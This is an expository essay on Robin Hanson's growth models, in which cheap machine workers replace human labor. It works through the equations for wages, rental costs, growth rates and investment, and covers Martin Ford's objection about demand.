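# Growth models in which cheap machine intelligence substitutes for human labor

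## What the models ask and the economics needed to read them

Growth models describe how an economy's output changes over time as its workers, equipment and technology change. In the standard models, machines help people, so a worker with better tools produces more and usually earns more. A smaller group of models also includes machines that can do a person's job without the person. Economists use these models to work out what would happen to wages, growth and the number of workers if computers could do human jobs and kept getting cheaper.

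The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, traces the worry that machines will replace human labor back at least to David Ricardo in 1821. Since then machines seem mostly to have raised the demand for skilled labor, and most economists expected this to continue. A few famous economists, including Keynes and Leontief, disagreed. So did many computer scientists, who compared workers to horses, which became more useful with carriages and were then replaced by cars.

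In Hanson's models, the same equations can produce rising or falling wages. While hardware is expensive, computers do few jobs and wages rise with output. Once hardware is cheap enough, computers do most jobs, wages can fall, and world output doubles in 18 months or less instead of 16 years.

### Where the models come from

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) had already described the central idea in words. An upload is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, built by recording the brain's small units and their connections. Hanson compares uploading to moving a program onto a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, and compares AI in the usual sense to writing the program from scratch.

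Wages depend on how easily uploads can be copied. Suppose an uploaded contract lawyer is willing to be copied as long as the copy's life would be worth living. More copies are worth making as long as a contract lawyer's wage more than covers a copy's living costs and the loan payments on its hardware. The copying stops when the wage has fallen to about the lowest that any such lawyer will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers, and a large fraction of them may be copies of one person. Copies don't need to grow up or go to law school, so money and factory capacity are the main limits on how fast their number grows.

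On 30 September 1998 Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, told an email list that he had finally done the formal analysis. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, described a simple growth model of "uploads or AIs" in which growth rates could rise tenfold or more while wages fell as fast as computer prices. The fuller paper is titled *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Hanson dates it to October 1998 on his web page *The Economics of Science Fiction*, but economists usually cite it as 2001, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) do in their review of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Hanson's CV lists the paper as neither peer reviewed nor edited, so the algebra is worth checking, and it is short enough for a patient reader to check.

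According to the web page, Hanson thinks writers of realistic science fiction often combine reasonable physics with laughable economics, while professional economists who look more than a few years ahead nearly always leave out specific machines. Hanson's larger aim was to put an imagined machine into ordinary economic equations and see what followed.

The paper presents three models, each more realistic than the last. The first includes both ordinary computers, which help human workers but cannot replace them, and machine workers, which are computers with software that can do a human worker's job. In the second, computers gradually take over jobs along a continuous range. The third distinguishes hardware from software and raw labor from education.

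All three cover both programmed AI and uploads, because the equations include only what a machine worker costs and what it produces. Who owns the machine makes no difference either. When Joe Jenkins, a reader of the first version, objected that it assumed slavery, Hanson replied on 1 October 1998 that it did not, and that the results were the same with or without slavery.

### Output, inputs and pay

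A production function gives the most output obtainable from each combination of inputs. An open textbook chapter, Oregon State University's *Firms and Their Production Decisions*, illustrates it with a factory that has one assembly line for tablet computers. Five workers assemble 70 tablets, six assemble 78 and seven assemble 84. The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more worker, so it is 8 tablets for the sixth worker and 6 for the seventh. It shrinks because more workers share the same line.

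For a whole economy the most common choice is the form that Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas developed in the second quarter of the twentieth century, which Cottrell (2019), in *The Cobb–Douglas Production Function*, sets out for students. It multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a fixed power. Hanson's first model uses

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}$$

where Y is output per year, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is the quantity of ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education.

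In an invented example that leaves out ordinary computers, A is 1, α is 0.25, β is 0.5, and the economy has 16 workers and 100 units of capital. Output is the fourth root of 16 times the square root of 100, or 2 × 10 = 20.

In this form, an input's marginal product is its exponent times output, divided by the quantity of the input. For labor that is 0.25 × 20 / 16, or about 0.31, and for capital it is 0.5 × 20 / 100, or 0.1. Where firms compete for workers, the wage settles at labor's marginal product, because a firm that paid more would lose money on the last worker and a firm that paid less would lose that worker to a rival. The 16 workers together then receive 5, a quarter of output, and the owners of capital receive 10, or half.

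The exponents can therefore be read as shares of the product, which is why α, β and γ are called product shares. In the example, the exponents leave a quarter of output unassigned. This remainder, 1 − α − β − γ in the full model, is the fixed-factor share, and it represents inputs such as land that nobody can make more of. Hanson notes that when the exponents add up to less than one, they are only lower bounds on what each input receives, because somebody gets the remainder and the model doesn't specify who.

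National accounts give a rough idea of real shares. By Cottrell's figures, employees' pay in the United States ranged from about 61 to 68 percent of national income between 1960 and 2017. Whelan (2021) warns in *Growth Accounting* that using such data to set exponents assumes perfect competition, and that the shares also depend on monopoly power where firms have it. Hanson's α is also narrower than the wage share, because the part of a wage that rewards education counts as income from K.

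### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. If capital in the example rises from 100 units to 400, output doubles to 40 and labor's marginal product doubles to about 0.63, although the workers and their skills are unchanged. In a Cobb-Douglas function, every input complements every other in this way, which is how ordinary computers raise wages in Hanson's model.

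A perfect substitute can replace another input at a fixed rate, however much of it the economy already uses. Hanson brings machine workers in by splitting labor into two parts that simply add up:

$$L = H + U$$

with H for human workers and U for machine workers. Go back to 100 units of capital and let 65 machine workers join the 16 people. Labor is now 81, the fourth root of 81 is 3, and output rises from 20 to 30. Labor's marginal product is now 0.25 × 30 / 81, or about 0.09. Output is up by half and the human wage is down by 70 percent. (The example holds capital still, which a growing economy would not do. Whether wages stay down after investors have added capital is a harder matter and depends on assumptions that the example leaves out.)

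One invention can both complement human labor and substitute for it. Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics of the Singularity*, gives the example of the mass-produced car, which raised the pay of machinists and designers and lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands. Hanson explains that the tasks in an economy mostly complement one another, while a person and a machine may be substitutes within a single task. Which effect is stronger overall depends on how many tasks machines have taken over.

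### Scale and growth

Returns to scale describe how output changes when all the modeled inputs double. Doubling the example economy's inputs to 32 workers and 200 units of capital raises output from 20 to 33.6. Output less than doubles because the exponents add up to 0.75, so the economy has diminishing returns. If the exponents added up to one, output would exactly double (constant returns), and if they added up to more than one, it would more than double (increasing returns).

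Hanson assumes diminishing returns to the whole set of inputs, because otherwise growth could speed up without end and the model would have no steady rate to calculate. He also uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which a fixed supply of land slows growth but never stops it. Growth would eventually stall if more machines were of little use without more land. Trammell and Korinek also use the Cobb-Douglas form. They argue that natural resources are unlikely to impose a hard limit on growth in the foreseeable future, and put the resource share of output at under 5 percent.

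A growth rate is the yearly change in a quantity divided by the quantity itself, which is the same thing as the yearly change in its natural logarithm. Hanson writes it ln′Y. Logarithms are convenient because they turn products into sums and powers into multiples, so the production function becomes

$$\ln' Y = \ln' A + \alpha \ln' L + \beta \ln' K + \gamma \ln' M$$

and Whelan derives the two-input version of this line step by step. With the exponents of the example, suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year, labor grows by 2 percent and capital by 4. Output then grows by 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5 percent.

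At a steady growth rate g, output doubles every 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 3.5 percent growth, output doubles in about 20 years. eCampusOntario's *The Rule of 70* gives a quick estimate by rounding 0.693 to 0.7 and dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate.

Growth can be measured as a continuous rate, using logarithms, or as the percentage change over a year. The two measures are nearly equal at familiar growth rates but differ noticeably at 40 percent. Output growing at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year doubles in 21 months, while output that is 40 percent larger at the end of each year takes 25. Similarly, a price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7 percent a year but is 29 percent lower after one year.

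### Technology that the model takes as given

Hanson's main models do not explain why technology improves or hardware gets cheaper. The general technology level A, the human population H, and the hardware price P (the price of a unit of computer capital in units of general output) follow paths set outside the model. Economists call such quantities exogenous. In an endogenous model, technology improves because of something that happens in the economy, such as research or experience in production, so faster growth can speed up improvement, which can in turn speed up growth.

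In October 1998, a reader named Doug Bailey suggested that an endogenous model might suit AI better. Hanson replied that such models produce large changes in growth rates more easily and that economists agree less about how to write them, so a dramatic speedup from one would have looked "cooked". Two days later he added that he meant the exogenous version more as a lower bound on growth than as the closest match to reality, and that simple models are easier to compare and evaluate. The fuller paper includes one endogenous variation, with much more dramatic results.

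Leaving out the feedback from growth to technology is a conservative choice, because it lowers the estimate of growth. But the models also assume that hardware keeps getting cheaper at a constant rate. If that decline slowed, growth with machine workers would be lower than Hanson's figures.

### The other simplifications

Several more assumptions keep the equations short:

- Capital never wears out.
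- Investors can have any kind of capital built instantly, machine workers included, and can use it at once.
- Output is one general product, which people either consume or turn into capital, and every kind of capital takes the same mix of inputs to make.
- Wages are competitive, so human labor earns its marginal product.
- Investors shift their money until no kind of capital offers a better return than another. The interest rate stays constant while growth is steady, and there is no uncertainty.
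- The human population grows at a fixed rate, and people spend a fixed fraction of their time at work. Hanson relaxes the second half of this in one variation.
- Nobody creates new kinds of jobs, and no government steps in. Hanson thought political intervention quite possible, but wanted to know first what would happen without it.

Ignoring depreciation is the less serious simplification. If capital wore out at a constant rate, the economy would hold less of it, but the steady growth rate would not change. This result follows from the paper's equations, though the paper does not state it. Assuming instant construction is harder to defend, because delays matter more the faster an economy grows. At 4 percent growth, a plant that takes a year to build opens in an economy 4 percent larger than when it was ordered. If output doubles every 18 months, the economy is nearly 60 percent larger by then.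 Hanson does not estimate how such delays would affect the transition.

The modeler first writes down how inputs make output and how people spend and invest, then solves for the point at which machine workers become worth building, the wage, and the growth rate before and after that point. The next step is to add jobs that machines take over gradually and technology that improves with experience. The modeler then chooses the parameters, above all the product shares and the speed at which hardware gets cheaper, and finally checks the results against actual data on wages, investment and growth.

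## When machine workers are built and what they do to wages

Hanson's simplest model adds as little as possible to the standard one. It combines the Cobb-Douglas production function with the split of labor into human and machine workers:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

One unit of U is therefore whatever amount of hardware does one person's work. A second equation tracks where the output goes:

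$$Y = C + K' + P\,(M' + U')$$

C is yearly consumption, and a prime marks the yearly change in a quantity, so K′ is the year's addition to general capital. A unit of general capital costs one unit of output. A unit of hardware costs P, whether it becomes an ordinary computer or a machine worker. Suppose output is 100, people consume 80, and investors put 14 into general capital. The remaining 6 buys two units of hardware if P is 3, and four if P is 1.5.

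Hanson gives computers a separate price because hardware has long been getting cheaper much faster than other goods. Software counts as part of M if its price falls like that of hardware, and as part of K otherwise.

With a subscript on Y marking the input, the marginal products are

$$Y_L = \frac{\alpha Y}{L}, \qquad Y_K = \frac{\beta Y}{K}, \qquad Y_M = \frac{\gamma Y}{M}$$

Hanson's paper misprints the last of these as αY/M. With the paper's sample values (α = 0.25 and γ = 0.02), the misprint would make an ordinary computer look 12.5 times as productive as it is. The later equations use γ correctly, so the error doesn't affect the results.

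### What it costs to hold a computer for a year

An investor who builds one more unit of general capital gives up one unit of consumption now and can get it back later by building one unit fewer. General capital doesn't wear out in this model and its price never changes, so the only cost of holding it is the interest the money could have earned. Investors keep building until the marginal product of capital falls to the interest rate, or Y_K = I.

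A computer loses value while its owner holds it, so the investor also has to ask whether to buy now or wait for a lower price. Take a short wait of length Δt. An investor who waits earns interest of I × P × Δt on the money and then pays less for the machine, because the price has changed by P′ × Δt, a negative number. An investor who buys at once gets the machine's output in the meantime, Y_M × Δt. The two choices are equally good when

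$$Y_M = I P - P' = P\,(I - \ln' P)$$

where ln′P, the growth rate of the price, is negative when hardware gets cheaper, so subtracting it adds to the cost. The right-hand side is the rental cost. Hanson gets the same formula by adding up the discounted output over the holding period and letting the period shrink to nothing.

Economists have used this formula since Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson's 1967 paper on tax policy and investment. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, a set of teaching notes, derives it by comparing money in the bank with a machine that an investor buys, rents out and resells. Hanson uses the same formula but assumes that machines don't wear out.

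In an example calculated from the formula, not taken from Hanson's paper, if P halves every two years, ln′P is −0.347. If interest is 9.3 percent, the rental cost is (0.093 + 0.347) × P, or 0.44P. A machine that costs $100,000 then has to earn at a rate of $44,000 a year when new, of which $9,300 covers interest and $34,700 covers the loss of value. If the price were constant, it would have to earn only $9,300 a year.

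At any given price P, a machine therefore costs more to hold if prices are falling faster. If hardware prices halved every year, the rental cost would be 0.79P, and some purchases that are profitable at the slower rate of decline would no longer be. The faster decline soon offsets this by lowering P.

### The point at which investors build machine workers

A machine worker adds the same amount to output as one more human would, and this amount, Y_L, is the competitive wage. While the wage is below the rental cost, a machine worker would earn less than it costs to hold, so nobody builds one and the number of machine workers, U, stays at zero.

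Once the wage would exceed the rental cost, a machine worker is profitable and investors build them. Each one adds to L, which lowers Y_L and with it the wage of every human. The building continues until the wage is back down to the rental cost and there is no extra profit left. So the wage, w, follows two different rules:

$$w = \frac{\alpha Y}{H} \quad \text{while } U = 0, \qquad\quad w = P\,(I - \ln' P) \quad \text{once } U > 0$$

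Hanson compares the marginal product of labor, Y_L, with that of ordinary computers, Y_M. There are no machine workers while Y_L is less than Y_M, and the two are equal afterwards. This is equivalent to comparing Y_L with the rental cost of a computer, because investors always hold some ordinary computers, and hold just enough to bring Y_M down to that cost.

At the rental cost of 0.44P from the example above, a machine costs as much as a worker paid $50,000 a year when its price, P, is about $114,000. At a price of $200,000, the machine would cost $88,000 a year, so employers would hire the person.

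Someone has to pay for the machine in advance and recover the money from what it earns. Hanson mentions that this would work if investors owned the machines and collected their wages, or if the machines were autonomous and repaid a debt.

The switch to machine workers can come because hardware gets cheaper, because wages rise, or both. With Hanson's sample parameters, wages grow by about 2.8 percent a year before the switch. If renting a machine worker initially cost ten times the wage, this wage growth and a halving of hardware prices every two years would together close the gap in about six years. Wage growth alone would take about 82 years.

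Trammell and Korinek build a model on this second route, inspired by Hanson's, in which the price of a robot never changes. Investors divide their capital between equipment, which helps workers, and robots, which replace them. As equipment accumulates and technology improves, an additional worker adds more output, until a robot is worth more than the equipment the same money would buy. If equipment has an exponent of one third in the production function, this happens once equipment per worker is worth more than half the price of a robot, so a $200,000 robot would become worth building when each worker had $100,000 of equipment. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines able to do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

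I find no reason in either model to expect early signs of the switch in wage data, because until it happens wages are proportional to output per person, as they would be if machine workers were impossible.

 

### Wages before and after the switch

Cheaper hardware affects wages in both periods, but in opposite directions. Before the switch, a lower P leads firms to use more ordinary computers, which raises output and therefore the wage. With Hanson's sample values, each halving of P raises the wage by about 2.9 percent, once investors have adjusted their other capital. After the switch, each halving of P cuts the wage in half if interest stays constant. (Both figures follow from the model's equations. The paper does not print them.)

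The table continues the $50,000 example, with wages growing 2.8 percent a year before the switch and the hardware price halving every two years throughout.

| Years from the switch | Price of a machine worker | Rental cost at 9.3% interest | Wage at 9.3% interest | Wage if interest reaches 50% within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | $455,000 | $200,000 | $44,700 | $44,700 |
| −2 | $227,000 | $100,000 | $47,300 | $47,300 |
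| 0 | $114,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $56,900 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $48,100 |
| 4 | $28,400 | $12,500 | $12,500 | $24,100 |
| 10 | $3,550 | $1,560 | $1,560 | $3,010 |

The last column matters because interest probably would not stay at 9.3 percent. People who expect to be much richer next year want a higher return for putting off consumption. In the investor's equation that Trammell and Korinek use, the interest rate equals the rate at which people discount the future plus a multiple of the growth rate of their consumption. The multiple is one in the logarithmic case, which Hanson gives as an example. An assumed discount rate of 5 percent and growth of 4.3 percent give the 9.3 percent used here. If growth rose to 45 percent, as it does with Hanson's sample parameters, interest would rise to 50 percent.

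At 50 percent interest, the rental cost is 0.85P instead of 0.44P. The price of hardware then has to fall by almost another half before a machine worker costs no more than a given wage, which takes about two years at the assumed rate of decline. The rise in interest delays the fall in wages by that long but does not prevent it.

Hanson writes that wages fall with P "unless interest rates rise very rapidly". That exception is hard to sustain, because holding the wage at $50,000 would require interest rates of 53 percent two years after the switch, 141 percent after four years and 317 percent after six. Hanson had already limited the result to "steady growth", when the interest rate is constant, in the 1998 announcement.

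Later models also link wages to machine costs, but in some of them wages do not keep falling. In one scenario in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), automation outpaces capital accumulation, and wages collapse to the return on a unit of capital and stay there. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) ties wages to the cost of the computing power that could replicate a person's work, but total wages in its model never fall below their starting level as long as returns to scale are constant and only labor and computing power are scarce.

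### Adding wear and electricity

In Hanson's model, the cost of running a machine worker means the rental cost and nothing else. The machine never breaks, and it uses no power that its owner has to pay for separately. Both omissions are easy to repair. If a fraction δ of the hardware wears out each year and the machine uses electricity worth E, the yearly cost becomes

$$P\,(I + \delta - \ln' P) + E$$

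The wear term comes from the Hall-Jorgenson formula. Assuming δ is 20 percent, the first part of the cost rises from 0.44P to 0.64P. The price of a machine worker must then fall to about $78,000, instead of $114,000, to match a $50,000 wage, so the switch comes about a year later. Wear does not change how fast wages fall afterwards, because the cost of wear falls along with P.

The electricity cost, E, does not depend on the price of hardware. A machine's owner will switch it off if it earns less than the power it uses costs, so the wage can approach E but cannot fall below it.

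Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the power draw of one AI chip at around 1,000 watts. Suppose a machine worker needs one such chip, running all year, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its power would cost $876 a year, which would be the lowest possible wage. If it needed ten chips, the lowest possible wage would be $8,760. If the wage at the switch is $50,000, $876 is less than 2 percent of it. In the 9.3 percent column of the table, the rental cost takes almost 12 years to fall that far.

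Hardware still costs more than electricity in actual data centers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year to own and run. Its paper *The finances of AI* attributes 60 percent of the total to servers. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt used around the clock costs about $876,000 a year before cooling and other overhead, or roughly a tenth of the total. For now, leaving electricity out of a model changes the date of the switch to machine workers very little.

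The floor can also move. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips double their computation per watt about every 2.7 years, though it also puts the gain at roughly 40 percent a year, which would mean doubling in about two years. If a machine worker needs a fixed amount of computation, E falls as long as this improvement continues, and the wage can keep falling with it. The floor becomes fixed only when efficiency stops improving, and it would rise if electricity became more expensive.

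A wage floor set by the cost of electricity may be too low for a person to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that in an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and the shortage of labor would push wages back up. Machine workers remove that protection because they can supply the labor at any wage that covers their upkeep. Barnett expects their energy costs eventually to be lower than a human's for the same work, partly because machines don't get tired or lose concentration.

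### More workers and less output for each

If machines count as workers, output per worker falls along with the wage after the switch. The wage is α times output per worker, so the two fall in proportion. If α is 0.25 and the wage falls from $50,000 to $25,000, output per worker falls from $200,000 to $100,000.

Total output grows throughout, but the number of workers grows faster. Suppose an economy starts with 100 human workers and no machine workers, then grows steadily at 45 percent a year for two years while the rental cost halves. Output rises to about 2.5 times its starting level. The workforce rises to about 490, of whom 103 are human, so each worker produces half as much on average.

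Each worker has less to work with, although the machines are no less capable. At a constant interest rate, general capital grows only as fast as output, so capital per worker also halves in those two years, and fixed factors such as land do not grow at all. Investors accept the lower output per machine because a machine costs half as much to hold.

Hanson calls these implications Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until wages fall to what workers need to survive. Here the growing population is mostly machines, and wages fall to the cost of renting one. That cost keeps falling, unlike the fairly constant cost of living of Malthus's workers, so wages keep falling too, until something like the cost of electricity stops machines from getting cheaper.

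Total output still grows, and the machine workers' wages go to the people who own them or lent the money to build them. If people keep a constant fraction of all capital, including machine workers, their income from that capital can grow rapidly while their own wages fall.

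## Calculating growth before and after machine workers

How much faster total output grows after the switch to machine workers follows from the production function and from the returns that investors require.

### The growth equation

In growth rates, the production function is

$$g = \ln' A + \alpha \ln' L + \beta \ln' K + \gamma \ln' M$$

Technology growth is given, and the growth of the three inputs has to be worked out.

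General capital earns βY/K, which equals the interest rate. This rate is constant while growth is steady, so Y/K is constant too, and K grows at the same rate as output, g.

Ordinary computers earn γY/M, which equals the rental cost P(I − ln′P). The part in brackets is constant, so the rental cost falls as fast as the hardware price. M therefore has to grow faster than output by that same rate, which gives ln′M = g − ln′P. If output grows by 4 percent and the price falls by 35 percent, the quantity of computers grows by 39 percent.

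Before the switch, labor is the human population and grows at ln′H. After it, labor earns the same rental cost as a computer, so L also grows at g − ln′P. Putting these rates into the production function and collecting the g terms gives

$$g = \frac{\ln' A + \alpha \ln' H - \gamma \ln' P}{1-\beta-\gamma} \quad \text{before}, \qquad g = \frac{\ln' A - (\alpha+\gamma) \ln' P}{1-\beta-\alpha-\gamma} \quad \text{after}$$

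Hanson reaches the same result by first rewriting the production function in terms of marginal products, and prints both cases as one equation:

$$g = \frac{\ln' A + \tilde\alpha \ln' H - \tilde\gamma \ln' P}{1-\beta-\tilde\gamma}$$

Before the switch, α̃ is α and γ̃ is γ. After it, α̃ is zero and γ̃ is α + γ.

The top line adds up three sources of growth from outside the model: better technology, population growth multiplied by the share of human labor, and the fall in hardware prices multiplied by the share of everything made of hardware.

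The denominator accounts for the feedback from output to capital. With Hanson's numbers, β + γ is 0.52 before the switch. If technology raises output by 1 percent, investors add 1 percent to their capital and computers, which raises output by another 0.52 percent. That leads to more investment and another 0.27 percent, and so on, for a total of 1/0.48, or 2.08 percent. After the switch, investors can also build more labor, so labor's share is added to the sum, which becomes 0.77. A 1 percent gain from technology then raises output by a total of 4.35 percent.

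### Hanson's numbers

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Each year the population grows by 1.5 percent and general technology improves by 1 percent. Hardware prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7 percent a year.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Population: 1.5% × α̃ | 0.38% | 0 |
| Cheaper hardware: 34.7% × γ̃ | 0.69% | 9.36% |
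| Sum | 2.07% | 10.36% |
| Divide by 1 − β − γ̃ | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth rate | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

Cheaper hardware accounts for almost 41 of the 45 percentage points. Its weight rises from 0.02 to 0.27 because hardware now does the work of people as well as computers. Raising the weight alone, with the divisor kept at 0.48, would give growth of about 22 percent, while reducing the divisor alone would give 9 percent.

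The growth rates of 4.3 percent before the switch to machine workers and 45 percent after it are continuous rates. Compounded over a full year, they come to 4.4 percent and 57 percent. Hanson's paper gives growth before the switch first as 4.3 percent and later as 4.4 percent, and compounding would explain the difference.

### How well the values are supported

Hanson calls the values conservative but cites no source for the product shares, the population rate or the technology rate. The hardware price is the best supported. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) cites Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil as observing that computer hardware had grown for decades with a doubling time of one to two years. Halving the price every two years is at the slow end of that range. That paper also estimates the recent doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years, close to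 the 16 years that the model produces.

Population growth hardly matters. With none at all, growth before the switch would be 3.5 percent, and growth afterwards would still be 45.

Hanson seems to have chosen the 1 percent growth rate for general technology to reach a familiar total growth rate. When he tries larger product shares, he lowers technology growth to keep the total the same.

With γ, the share of ordinary computers, at 0.02, the model economy spends about 1.8 percent of its output each year on new computers before the switch (calculated from the equations, with interest at 9.3 percent). This is a good match for American spending on information processing equipment, which Trammell and Korinek put at $0.5 trillion out of $29 trillion in 2024, or 1.7 percent. However, the comparison covers only one country and a slightly different category of equipment.

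Hanson does not explain the split between raw labor (α) and capital with education (β), which is the weak point of the calculation. Moving 0.1 from β to α, and adjusting technology to keep growth before the switch at 4.3 percent, raises growth afterwards to 61 percent, with a doubling time of about 14 months. Moving 0.1 the other way lowers it to 29 percent, with a doubling time of 29 months. (Neither result is in the paper.) All three versions fit the growth record equally well, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Growth after the switch depends even more on the fixed-factor share, which is 0.23 in all three.

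### What the economy would have to invest

Hanson's paper gives the growth rates but not the corresponding investment, which can be calculated. As a multiple of yearly output, general capital is worth β/I and hardware is worth γ̃/(I − ln′P). Multiplying each value by its growth rate gives yearly investment as a share of output. The table again uses logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 5 percent.

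| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 9.3% | 50% |
| General capital, in years of output | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Invested in general capital | 23% of output | 45% of output |
| Invested in hardware | 2% of output | 25% of output |
| Consumed | 75% of output | 30% of output |
| Growth of computer capital | 39% a year | 80% a year |

The result requires the interest rate to rise. At 9.3 percent, investors would want general capital worth 5.4 years of output. Expanding that stock by 45 percent a year, along with the hardware, would take nearly three times the economy's annual output. A higher rate makes investors use less capital, which reduces the required investment to an amount the economy can produce.

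Investing 70 percent of output would still be extraordinary. *Investment forecast*, a ranking of International Monetary Fund figures, puts average investment across 165 countries in 2025 at about 24 percent of GDP, very close to the model's figure before the switch. Bhutan had the highest share, at about 60 percent. China's share peaked at 46.6 percent in 2011, according to CEIC's *China Investment*.

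National investment figures also include spending that only replaces worn-out assets. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute, describes this spending as a large share of productive investment in the United States. If 5 percent of general capital and 20 percent of hardware in Hanson's model wore out each year, investment would be 34 percent of output before the switch and 71 percent after it. Wear adds little to investment after the switch because interest rates are already so high that investors hold much less capital.

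The 70 percent investment share depends far more on how willing people are to postpone consumption. Logarithmic utility implies that they are quite willing. If the interest rate instead had to rise by two percentage points for each point of consumption growth, it would reach 95 percent after the switch. Investors would then hold less capital, and investment would be 40 percent of output, slightly less than China's 40.6 percent in 2024. Growth would still be 45 percent, because the growth equation does not include the interest rate. So an economy could grow this fast without an unprecedented investment rate, at least once it had settled into the new pattern.

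Computer capital growing by 80 percent a year doubles in a little over ten months. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips in use doubled about every ten months over six years, but that growth was on a smaller scale. In the model economy, the share of output invested in hardware rises from less than 2 percent before the switch to a quarter afterwards. Chip factories, power stations and mines would have to expand to match.

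### Getting from one growth rate to the other

Growth could not jump to 45 percent on the day of the switch. General capital starts out worth 5.4 years of output and has to end up worth one year of output. In Hanson's equations, owners can turn surplus capital back into output and spend it on machine workers. Real owners cannot do that with a road or an office block, so they would have to wait for output to catch up.

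If the stock of general capital stays constant and all investment goes into hardware, the same equations give initial output growth of about 13 percent a year, three times the old rate. This requires investing about 27 percent of output, barely more than before. But annual output would take more than 13 years to grow as large as the stock of general capital, and longer if investors add to that stock in the meantime. The 18-month doubling time therefore describes an economy more than a decade after the switch, unless owners can dismantle much of their general capital. Wages would fall from the start by about 32 percent a year, almost as fast as hardware prices, because the interest rate would initially rise by only about one percentage point a year.

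The world economy has never grown at anything close to 45 percent. A Coefficient Giving report on explosive growth discusses this objection and argues that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out faster growth in the future, since growth has sped up greatly over history.

Hanson also offers a historical defense. *Long-Term Growth* describes the past two million years as a sequence of growth modes. In the version Hanson prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the doubling time under industry is approaching 6.3 years. If the next speedup resembles earlier ones, the doubling time after it would be one to two weeks. A simpler version of the model gives a range from under three weeks to four years. Eighteen months falls inside that range, but so would almost any fast rate, and the estimate rests on very few past transitions.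 The predicted dates are even less reliable. The machine intelligence paper cites a median forecast, from the 1998 version of this history, that output would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, but that year passed without the speedup.

### Whether anyone could buy the output

Martin Ford, a business owner who wrote a book on automation, thought the model failed for a simpler reason. In *Artificial Intelligence - Economics and Job Market Impact*, Ford (2009) argued that if wages collapsed, consumption would collapse too, because wages pay for most of it, and frightened households would cut their spending even further. He argued that investment could not fill the gap, because businesses invest to sell to consumers later. Rising share prices could not fill it either, because a share is worth only the future cash it will bring in, and that cash has to come from customers. Ford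 compared the prosperity of the owners in Hanson's model to a bubble with nothing to start it.

Hanson replied that the income workers lose goes to the owners of capital, and that producers can make what the rich want instead of mass-market goods. Ford (2009) quotes this reply in a rejoinder. In another comment, quoted in *Robin Hanson's Reply to the Luddites*, Hanson wrote that demand does not depend on redistribution.

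In the baseline case, of every 100 units of output in the new steady state, the owners of general capital receive 50, the owners of hardware 27, and the owners of land and other fixed factors 23. Human wages are a vanishingly small share. The recipients consume 30 units and invest 70, so all the output is bought, and most of it is factories and computers.

But the model can't show that demand would hold up, because it assumes that it does. Its spending equation makes output equal to consumption plus investment, so people invest whatever they don't consume. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) builds a much more detailed simulation, with households that differ in wealth and spend little of their income from capital. It also assumes that investment absorbs whatever people save, so it can't show that demand would hold up either.

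*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) covers the half of the problem that can be modeled. In the paper, concentrated share ownership limits how much of the profit from AI turns into consumption. This is consistent with Hanson's calculation, in which consumption falls from 75 to 30 percent of output, so Ford's objection is essentially about investment.

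Ford was right that investment depends on future consumption, and this is also true in Hanson's model. Investors accept consuming 30 percent of output because total consumption grows by 45 percent a year, which multiplies it by 90 in ten years. Hardly any of that growth comes from wages, so the owners have to want the added consumption themselves or be willing to pay for other people to have it.

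Imas raises the same issue in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, asking who would buy the extra output if the wage share collapsed. JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* describes a scenario in which demand fails because the owners of capital already have all they want. Trammell and Korinek derive a similar condition. In their model with perfect substitution and improving machines, reluctance to save can stop growth from accelerating only if people's unwillingness to postpone consumption rises without limit as they get richer. Hanson denies that people stop wanting more. Under logarithmic utility they never do, because each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. The existing rich do keep investing, which supports Hanson's view, but nobody has observed how people behave when their consumption rises 90-fold in a decade.

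The model also has only one product, so it cannot represent Ford's worry about mass markets. A phone designed for a billion customers would cost far more per unit if only a thousand people bought it. Chip production would offset some of this loss of scale, since an economy that spends a quarter of its output on hardware would make chips in enormous volumes.

### Demand during the transition

Ford's reply focused on the transition. In his scenario, unemployment passes 15 and then 20 percent, homeowners who expect to lose their jobs stop paying their mortgages, and consumption and investment go into "free fall" together. Hanson granted that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive but denied that production would therefore fall. Ford countered that production had fallen in the recession then under way.

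Ford has the better argument on this point. Hanson's model has no banks, debts or unemployment, and its investors know the future, so it cannot describe a slump. Actual investors act on expectations that can change. According to EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, companies are building data centers because they expect profits, and the spending would disappear if they stopped expecting them.

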